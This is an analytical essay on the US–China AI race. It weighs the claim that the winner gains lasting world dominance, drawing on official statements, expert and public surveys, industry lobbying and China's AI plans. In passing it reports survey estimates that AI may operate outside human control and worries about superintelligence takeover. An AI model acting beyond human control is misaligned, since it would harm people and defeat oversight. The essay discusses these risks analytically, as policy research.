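# The US–China AI race and the claim that the winner will dominate the world

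## What the race is and what winning it is said to bring

The US–China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in their economies and armed forces. American politicians and technology executives have described it as a race since about 2017. Many of them predict that the country that first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain lasting economic and military superiority over all others. If true, this prediction, the dominance claim, could justify enormous spending, tight trade restrictions and a high tolerance for accidents.

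### The basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions that a developer fits to huge quantities of text, images and other data. This fitting, called training, sets the values of the model's billions of internal numbers, known as parameters or weights. Both training a model and running it for users require computing power, or compute, which comes from data centres full of specialised chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

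The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish theirs. A model with published weights is an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can run it and adapt it. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, used a homely comparison in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026): a closed model is like going to a restaurant, while an open one is like getting the recipe. (Weights alone are perhaps closer to the cooked dish. As Edelman also pointed out, a developer can publish them and still hold back the training data.)

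Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They also say the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better ones, which would be better still at the research, and so on. This runaway process is called an intelligence explosion, and nobody knows whether one will happen.

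The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House announced that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to the term. When news reports quote an American official on super intelligence, the official may therefore mean a chatbot that exists today.

### The dominance claim in its official form

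In July 2025 the White House, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), declared that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The next sentence gives the reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and will reap "broad economic and military benefits". (The government's summary page, *AI Action Plan*, has "security" in place of "military".)

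This is a weaker claim than the word "dominance" suggests. The winner is the country with the largest ecosystem, meaning the largest collection of chips, models and applications that other people build on. That country gains broad benefits and influence over standards, but the benefits need not be exclusive or permanent. The introduction does not mention AGI. President Trump goes further at the front of the document, where he calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He is aiming for lasting supremacy, though only in technology.

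Trump's statements of 2026 are blunter. In July he said that the United States must stay ahead of China in the race to dominate AI, which he ranked above the internet in long-term significance, as IANS reported in *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September reporters asked him whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He answered that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He added that winning would itself help to deal with the technology's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Later that month he told a White House audience that the race would have a winner and a loser, and he doubted that second place existed, as MK reported in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).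 His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said at another White House event that the leading nation in AI would end up as the leading military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*.

These statements mix two claims of very different strength. The weaker is that leading in AI is an advantage. A country with better models can expect its companies to sell more, its armed forces to plan and fight somewhat better, and engineers abroad to get used to its tools. This is hard to dispute. Leading in electricity and the internet also brought advantages, but it did not let any country dominate the others.

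The strong version is the dominance claim itself, that the country that wins the race gains lasting superiority over all others. This requires a level of capability past which the followers cannot catch up, or cannot catch up in time. It also requires a way to turn that capability into power over states with their own armies and nuclear weapons. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

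What a sensible government would do depends on which version is true. On the weak version, a country that finishes six months behind loses some markets and bargaining power, and it might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a safer system. On the strong version, it loses nearly everything, so almost any gamble to avoid second place looks reasonable. Evidence for the weak version, such as evidence that AI is useful to armies, therefore does not support policies that depend on the strong one. The White House plan moves from the weak version to the strong one in consecutive sentences, listing some broad benefits and then concluding that winning is "imperative", just as America won the space race. That precedent fits the weak version better, because American astronauts reached the Moon first, in 1969, and the Soviet Union remained a military equal for another two decades.

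### From China's 2017 plan to the summits of 2026

American fear of losing an AI race began in 2017, by the account of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article openly critical of the whole idea. In that year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. (What Beijing has wanted from AI since then is a disputed question of its own.)

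In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. It called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Chips are the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily stop at a border, and a developer with fewer of them has less compute. After ChatGPT came out a month later, Transformer reports, the belief spread among American policymakers that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. This is the strong version of the claim, and for a time it shaped the effort to slow China down. Following the same logic, the U.S.-China Economic and Security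 Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI in 2024, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

On 20 January 2025 Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, argued that R1 proved how close the race was. He also said Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same.

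By the time the Action Plan followed in July, the official idea of victory had changed. Several people in the new administration doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks defined winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", with the stack covering everything from chips to applications. Under that definition, selling American chips abroad can count as progress, whereas those who expected a sudden leap to AGI had wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Transformer traces much of Washington's quarrelling over export controls to this disagreement.

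Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, with a fourth meeting expected in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The September meeting led to plans for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the November meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The competition continued despite these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's administration had tightened the chip restrictions again. After the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still wanted American companies to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous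 Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Four different contests

The word "race" implies a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. Sam Roggeveen finds the metaphor unsatisfactory for that reason in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in and around China, separates four contests that are each called the race. He argues against current American policy, but the division is useful even to readers who disagree with him.

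In a **sprint**, the only winner is the first to cross the finish line, usually taken to be AGI or superintelligence. Nobody can say where that line is. Edelman remarked that no memo will go out on the day someone reaches AGI, and that a form of it arguably exists already. Standard tests of ability have clear top scores, but Graylin notes that the lead changes about once a month and brings no durable advantage. Believers in the sprint can fairly reply that a threshold can exist without anyone seeing it in advance. If an intelligence explosion began, a country that was a few months ahead might gain a permanent lead. The strong version of the dominance claim depends on a scenario like this.

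Even when a race has a clear finish line, the value of crossing it first depends on the circumstances. Roggeveen gives the example of the atomic bomb. In the Second World War it mattered enormously who got the bomb first, because the powers were already fighting for survival. The American monopoly lasted four years, and in the Cold War coming second or even fourth seems to have mattered much less.

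In an **arms race**, two states build up their strength because each fears the other's. Each keeps its work secret and tries to deny the other what it needs. Winning means being stronger in a confrontation, or at least not weaker, and the contest has no natural end. It is often driven by a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The chip restrictions of November 2026 are a small example. Washington meant them to keep computing power from strengthening China's military, and Beijing promised countermeasures within a day. Talk alone can have a similar effect. According to Transformer, when the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues worry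 that the mere possibility of a takeover through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. On that view, the strong version of the claim is dangerous if governments believe it, even if it is false.

In a **contest of innovation**, countries compete to discover and make new things with AI, such as medicines, materials and robots. Many countries can win, and more than once. If a Chinese laboratory finds a drug, an American one can still find another, and patients in both countries may take both. The Action Plan's forecast of an industrial revolution and a "renaissance" fits this kind of contest. Success means faster growth and better health, and the country in second place gains nearly as much as the one in first.

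In **a contest for users**, each country tries to get the rest of the world to build on its chips and models. Sacks defines winning this way, and the Action Plan calls for American AI to become the "gold standard" everywhere. The plan also says open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in some businesses and in research. This contest never finishes, but a lead may last because companies that have built on one system find it costly to move to another. Leading brings real power, though far less than world domination. Edelman described European governments that fear depending on American AI because Washington might one day cut them off, which is a familiar kind of leverage.

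A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. Graylin thinks this is happening now, with the United States putting its money into the sprint and the arms race while China increasingly competes on innovation and users.

### States and companies

The US and Chinese governments are racing each other, and so are AI developers, whose closest competitors are mostly in their own country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said American companies are spending on data centres and compute because they are racing one another to AGI. Estimates put that spending at a trillion dollars or more for 2027. Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories fight each other for survival far more than they coordinate against the United States, although the state can still direct them when it sees a vital interest. Neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was working on before January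 2025.

So "America is ahead" usually means that one or two American companies are ahead. The government does not own their models, and their reasons for hurrying would remain even if China dropped out. A company can also use the race between states for its own ends. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about a scandal over his company's handling of personal data. He told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind its Chinese competitors.

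In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers should slow the rate at which their models become more capable, and Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI endorsed it. The next day Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and gave the US lead over China as his reason for not slowing down.

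## What elites believe about winning the race

Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI wins" could drive a race even if it is wrong, because governments act on what they believe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts between states arise from how leaders perceive one another's intentions, even where their interests do not clash. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends his argument to AI. In its foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank director Philip Reiner warn that officials may treat AI as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another.

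Several senior officials and technology executives state the strong version of the dominance claim with hardly any hedging. It is less clear how far the rest of the American elite agrees. Two 2026 surveys covered national security practitioners and foreign policy experts, but their main findings are about related questions, such as how soon AGI will arrive and how many actors will be able to build the best models.

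### Officials and executives

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Breitbart, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Svab reported the remark in *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (2026), an article for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, and consulted ten experts from the defence and cybersecurity sectors. Most of them thought the situation was less apocalyptic than that, but still serious. McDaniel Wicker of Babel Street, a company that sells AI-powered intelligence tools, compared a lead in AI to having the atomic bomb after the Second World War. He expected China to press its advantage if the United States fell far behind. That is a serious worry, but China could press its advantage without having won everything. Ten experts picked by a journalist are a tiny sample, but at least two of them work for companies that sell AI for security work,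 so they had little reason to understate the stakes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the strong version in 2024, writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He thought China could still compete, and that the survival of the free world was therefore at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which quotes Aschenbrenner and disagrees with him, also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Their claim is about which political system will spread, and it doesn't require conquest or permanent superiority. It does assume that who develops AGI first has lasting effects on world politics.

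The belief extends beyond Trump's circle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists recalling their background conversations with Biden's most senior officials. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation came back to China. They were "unusually blunt in private" that they weighed every move and every risk by whether it would stop China from getting there first. The journalists summed up the attitude as "Nothing else matters". This is a paraphrase, so it is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of its exact reasoning.

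*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view shared by both parties in Congress that AI policy must favour innovation and keep China from dominating the field. The parties differ over method, with Republicans warning against overregulation and Democrats replying that well-designed rules can help the country lead. Members of Congress can hold the shared view without believing that the winner will dominate the world, since they can want America ahead in AI for the same reasons that they want it ahead in aircraft or medicine.

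Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use the extra time to work on safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. That works only if the lead is long enough and the United States is willing to use it this way.

### A disagreement at Harvard

In 2020 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, argued that the United States can and must win the AI race. Allison made much the same case in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an article published under his name alone. He wrote that Beijing was already succeeding in its attempt to master AI. He expected AI to transform commerce and national security over the next two decades as much as semiconductors, computers and the web had in the previous quarter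 century.

This is a bold forecast, but the comparison supports the weak version of the dominance claim better than the strong one. American companies led in most of those earlier technologies, yet China became America's chief rival in the same quarter century. Even if AI is "as important as computers", the race "must be won" only if AI gives the leader a more lasting advantage than computers did.

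The economist Jason Furman, also at Harvard, denies that anybody can win. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he said that there is no finish line and that the competitors will keep racing. He compared the leading developers to carmakers raising a car's top speed from 300 miles an hour to 500, a difference that will matter to racing drivers and almost nobody else. He suggested that more and more people may likewise get by with models well short of the best, while the group that needs the best keeps shrinking.

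Furman puts cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research in that group. In security work, the second-best system may fail because a country's capabilities matter relative to its rival's. Being first also matters to a company's shareholders. For the economy as a whole, he expects much more to depend on how people adapt AI to their jobs than on which country reached the frontier first.

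He is also unsure that AI companies can repeat the success of Google and Facebook, which came to dominate their markets. People joined Facebook because their friends were already there, an attraction that economists call a network effect. A person can use Anthropic's Claude while everyone they know uses ChatGPT, and so far switching between them is fairly easy. If this holds, the contest for users may produce no lasting winner. (The point is weaker for businesses, which find it costlier to switch.)

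Furman also thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge in this field from spreading. He expects China and the US to copy each other's discoveries, and thinks a country can perhaps protect "a small edge". Kenneth Rogoff, another Harvard economist, likewise argued in August 2026 that rivals can copy breakthroughs.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept nearly all of this and still believe the dominance claim. Furman grants that the best model matters for a few uses, such as cutting-edge research, and AI research is one of them. In an explosion, the shrinking group of people who need the best model would include those who decide the race. So the disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own development faster than knowledge leaks out, and Furman's car comparison assumes that it can't.

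### What national security practitioners fear

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran their survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They sought out people with significant experience in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence, military planning and diplomacy, and 111 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. More than 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy in some form.

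The respondents are close to the right people to ask, but they are not a random sample. Officials who already work on AI may be more impressed and more frightened by it than their colleagues are. The survey was also supported by an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, which promotes a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The authors take sole responsibility for the analysis.

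Most respondents accept one premise of the case for sprinting, that AGI-like systems are near. About 63 percent expect them by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035, with superintelligence following about five years later. On that timeline, if the strong version of the dominance claim were true, the current decade would be decisive.

The respondents' ranking of threats does not show whether they believe the winner of the race will dominate. Adversaries' misuse of AI ranked first, with 72 percent placing it among the three greatest threats to American security, followed by automated disinformation at 51 percent. Respondents also worried that adversaries' AI could erode American technological superiority, and 54 percent thought that AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. But a hostile state or a criminal gang can misuse a second-rate model, so a person can rank misuse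 first without believing that first place brings dominance.

The answers about accidents say more, though indirectly. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, which is an enormous spread. The survey also had them estimate the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and state how much of that risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Only one in four gave a global catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 10 percent or more, so many of those who thought the risk had reached their limit must have set that limit below 10 percent. (The authors sometimes describe this result as a majority who think the risk exceeds what they would accept. "At or above" also includes people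 for whom it is only just tolerable.)

People who thought that losing to China meant losing everything would presumably tolerate far more than that. Shanahan and Reiner report that the respondents, given the choice, would not prioritise developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems and would shift the balance from speed towards safety. This seems to be evidence that practitioners as a group do not hold the strong version of the claim. But the inference is loose, because an official can find a risk unacceptable and still believe that a rival leaves the country no choice but to take it.

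Their own institutions take a different position. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank in New York, emailed a survey to its individual and corporate members and to the members of a network of foreign policy institutes abroad. It received 362 responses. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, does not present them as a representative sample. Among respondents who gave details about themselves, 84 percent lived in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Nearly three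 quarters rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, while 39 percent said the same of the technical side of AI.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, came closest to the dominance claim with a question about 2035: "how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered with a slider that ran from two or three actors being able to build frontier systems to dozens being able to do so independently.

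The experts CFR surveyed split almost evenly, with 46 percent expecting concentration and 54 percent expecting diffusion. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60 on the hundred-point scale. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the two camps hold incompatible views of how the technology will develop. One camp expects progress to keep depending on larger models, more data and more compute, which only a few can afford. The other expects better methods or chips to make frontier models small and cheap. If Brandt and Segal are right, these experts disagree more about engineering than about China.

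Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those 65 or older. The older group was the largest, so it pulled the total towards diffusion, but only slightly. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would put concentration at about 49 percent.

The result can count against the dominance claim but not for it. Slightly more than half of these experts expect dozens of actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, which would mean that no country had left the others permanently behind by then. The other 46 percent do not necessarily expect a single winner. Two or three actors could mean one American and one Chinese laboratory, or three companies in California, and the question does not distinguish between these outcomes.

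CFR did draw that distinction in another question, which asked respondents to choose the most likely AI landscape in 2035 from five descriptions. Three involve more than one strong competitor, such as a US–China duopoly far ahead of everyone else. In the other two, either the United States or China dominates and the other falls significantly behind. The written results give no figures for this question. Even a large vote for American dominance would have shown only that respondents expected a wide US lead in AI, not that they thought it would let Washington dictate to Beijing.

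Three quarters of the experts expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and nearly 70 percent thought frontier laboratories would gain the most. Many of them seem to expect power to shift from governments to companies, which is a further difficulty for the dominance claim. The claim assumes that the winning country's government will control whatever its companies build.

A survey could test the dominance claim more directly. One question in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes fairly close. Members of the public estimated how likely it was that, within the next decade or two, some country would gain a strategic advantage in AI and a global power imbalance favouring authoritarianism would follow. The example given is an authoritarian government that builds radically advanced AI first and can then "enforce their values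 amongst the rest of the world". The question connects being first with power over others, but it combines several events into one probability. A low answer might mean that the respondent doubts the technology, doubts that authoritarian states will be first, or doubts that being first matters. A clearer question would assume that one country leads, then ask how likely the other side is to catch up within a given number of years and what the leader could force a nuclear-armed rival to do in the meantime.

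### The public

Ordinary Americans have answered simpler questions through the American Life Panel, a standing group of survey respondents that the research organisation RAND maintains. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most of them thought it important for the United States to lead China in AI. RAND concluded that the public appears to agree with the Trump administration that winning the race should be a top national priority. That conclusion goes further than the finding, since people can call something important and still rank many other things above it.

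Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm than RAND's poll. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Wording may explain part of the gap, because RAND's question named China as the rival while Pew's asked about leading the world, and mentioning a rival tends to make people more competitive. Together, the two polls only weakly support the claim that most Americans think the race must be won.

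Both questions measure only whether people think leadership matters, which is a weaker claim than that the winner will dominate the world. A respondent who wants American companies to earn the profits would give the same answer as one who fears conquest by Chinese superintelligence. People's behaviour also suggests that many of them do not see every Chinese product as a threat. RAND points out that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults say they use TikTok.

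Pew also found that Americans were three times as likely to name China as the United States when asked which was more advanced in AI, although many were unsure. Most of Svab's experts thought the United States was more advanced. The American public's view is also common abroad. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and China came out ahead on AI capability and innovation in 11 of them, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Respondents' trust in China did not match their view of its capability. These polls are poor evidence of who is ahead, since most people have no way of comparing frontier models. They do suggest that a country can gain a reputation for leading in AI without being seen as dominating the world.

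The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a rare source on Chinese opinion, covers 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train much of China's elite. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. They leaned towards the view that safe development needs cooperation between the two countries, and about a quarter thought AI would develop safely with or without it. These students answered questions about safety more than two years ago, so their answers reveal little about whether Chinese officials think winning would bring dominance.

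### Who promotes the race story

Many promoters of the American belief work in the industry that the race would enrich. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim studied this promotion in 2026, and one of them presented their argument to a wider audience in Transformer. According to that article, Silicon Valley's largest companies now promote the race with China at every opportunity, including in newspaper advertisements and industry white papers.

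Around the time of Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang published an advertisement that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. A code below the text linked to a letter. The letter warned that China's abilities were growing rapidly and that America might fall behind, and it offered a five-point plan for winning.

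According to Transformer, Wang and his peers have argued for years that the United States and China are locked in an AI race and that China is an existential threat to American democracy, so America must win at all costs. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The Soviet Union was unable to do American democracy much harm after it launched the first satellite, and the same might be true of a hostile power that pulled ahead in AI. The argument also needs the dominance claim, that a lead in AI would give the winner power over the loser.

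The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supplied that missing step, with little argument for it. In an essay against safety regulation, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. His firm invests in AI companies, and readers who accept his ranking of risks will be less inclined to support rules that slow those companies down. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has used the race in a narrower dispute, telling the government that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances.

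The belief has also spread from the industry into government and scholarship through people who work in more than one of them. Schmidt went from running Google to chairing the government's commission on AI, and he and Allison together made the case for winning. In the article under his own name, Allison thanked a technology industry leader he had consulted, who wished to remain anonymous. None of this is improper. A government that wants to understand AI has to talk to people who build it, and it will tend to pick up their sense of urgency along with their knowledge.

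Some critics think the story was false from the start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one who calls the contest between the two countries "a fiction" in its origins and, to a large extent, still. This critic argues that nobody can race alone, and that almost everyone who promotes the stronger forms of the story is in the West. Kyle Chan of Brookings makes the milder criticism that the idea of a race "flattens everything". The first critic's argument depends on what China is really doing, which outsiders find hard to establish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive rules.

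### Why an interested speaker can still be right

Wang and Andreessen stand to gain from the race story, which explains why they repeat it so often but doesn't show that it is false. A speaker's interests matter most when the audience has to take their word for something, such as what a secret model can do. Anyone can check the argument that a lead in AI would bring power over other states, and Bostrom published a version of it in 2014, years before AI companies had much to gain in Washington.

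Some evidence also suggests that prominent believers mean what they say. Biden's officials had no AI company to promote, and according to Axios they put more weight on China in private than in public. People who use a threat as a pretext usually stress it more in public. Amodei wants democracies to reach AGI first, which suits an American developer, but he has also called for a slowdown, which would be odd if the race were only a sales pitch. Officials who hear mostly from one another and from the industry can still be sincere and wrong.

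Doubters have interests too. Graylin's long business career in and around China could influence his view of American policy, and the organisation that supported the survey of practitioners campaigns against superintelligence. Anyone who discounts Wang's view because of his motives has the same reason to discount the doubters' views, which leaves only the arguments to compare.

Furman calls the claim that America cannot slow down because of China "one part sincerity" and "one part convenient rationalization". He sees some truth in the sincere part, since a country does have to worry about how it compares with its rival in cybersecurity and military matters. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the race story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat on purpose. They add that the story could be self-fulfilling, because even if China is not racing towards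 superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to start once it becomes convinced that the United States is racing against it.

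## What China's leaders and companies are trying to achieve

Treating AI as a race can only create one if China is not already racing. Judging by its published plans and visible behaviour, the Chinese government probably isn't racing towards superintelligence, though it certainly wants to lead the world in AI. Its published policies are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use the technology. Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI, however, and by late 2026 a leading Communist Party journal had published discussion of the intelligence explosion.

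### The state's plans

China's main AI policy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. Its stated purpose is to integrate AI with every part of the economy and society and so bring about "a revolutionary leap in productivity" (translated in Geopolitechs, *China releases AI Plus policy*). It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation (China Daily, *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors*, 2025).

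China's targets are for how widely AI is used. China aims for "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Terminals are devices with AI built in, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Some newspapers have overstated these targets. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes a target of integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy, but AI assistants could be common in a country's offices long before most of its output depended on them. China could meet the penetration targets with models several months behind the best American ones.

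A follow-up plan for manufacturing is similarly practical. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls for officials to select 1,000 model enterprises and build a world-leading open-source ecosystem. Beijing encourages companies to share their best models, which a government would have good reason to keep secret if it expected the first superintelligence to rule the world. This is only moderate evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence, because a country behind the frontier gives away less by publishing, and free models attract users abroad.

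In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese developers were doing. But the planners also promised "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other advanced technologies. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), many researchers saw new confidence in the plan. One recalled that five years earlier, Chinese science officials had mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

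These readings are compatible, since a government can spend heavily on a technology and still want it to spread in an orderly way. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) reports that the plan is the first important national policy document to mention AGI. One mention in a long plan doesn't make AGI the goal, but sceptics of the race who think Beijing has no interest in AGI can no longer cite its absence from such documents.

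### AI in ports, factories and hospitals

On the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan describes the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that Chinese leaders take AI very seriously and want it used everywhere, from drug discovery to government services, but AGI is not their overriding goal. He says they took a similar approach to computers and the internet, which they valued most for what the rest of the economy could do with them. Edelman said on the same podcast that American laboratories are chasing the prize, while the Chinese government and its laboratories focus on applications.

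Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure. They note that China has more industrial robots at work than the rest of the world combined, and that it operates 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. They also report that DeepSeek's models have spread to 260 hospitals, in nearly every province.

The hospitals are better evidence of China's aims than the robots and ports, because China has been automating its factories for decades, and a robot arm on a welding line reveals little about whether anyone in Beijing wants superintelligence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian warns Americans against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, or a few examples for the whole picture. She is responding to the fear that China is winning, but the same caution applies to praise for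 its deployment of AI. Still, the examples fit the official plans, which suggests that officials mean what they write about using AI.

### Xi's speeches and China's spending

Xi Jinping told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth", and he wanted the region to "encourage the broad application of AI". His speech mentioned neither AGI nor a race (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). A day earlier, he had asked business executives for more cooperation on AI (Gulf News, 2026, *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026*). In Washington that September, he said that AI must stay under human control, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

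All of this matches the published plans, but Xi was speaking to foreigners whose trade and goodwill he wanted. He would have said much the same even if he were secretly racing to build superintelligence. His private remarks to senior Party officials would be far better evidence.

Spending is harder to fake, because training frontier models takes enormous amounts of compute. But a smaller buildout in China than in the US wouldn't prove that China is less ambitious, because export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. Chan thinks the controls are slowing them down.

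China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. Klaassen and McDonald report that it generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than the United States, the European Union and India combined. They think Beijing could build the world's largest data centres faster and more cheaply than the United States if it wanted to. State funding for computing clusters much larger than Chinese companies need to serve their customers would therefore be one of the clearer signs that Beijing had decided to sprint.

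### Military programmes

The evidence for an arms race is stronger. Beijing's new five-year plan prioritises the People's Liberation Army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networked information, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Two years earlier, the Chinese military was already building AI into air defence, and Chinese operators were using language models in campaigns to influence foreign opinion. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) mentions both as background to its survey.

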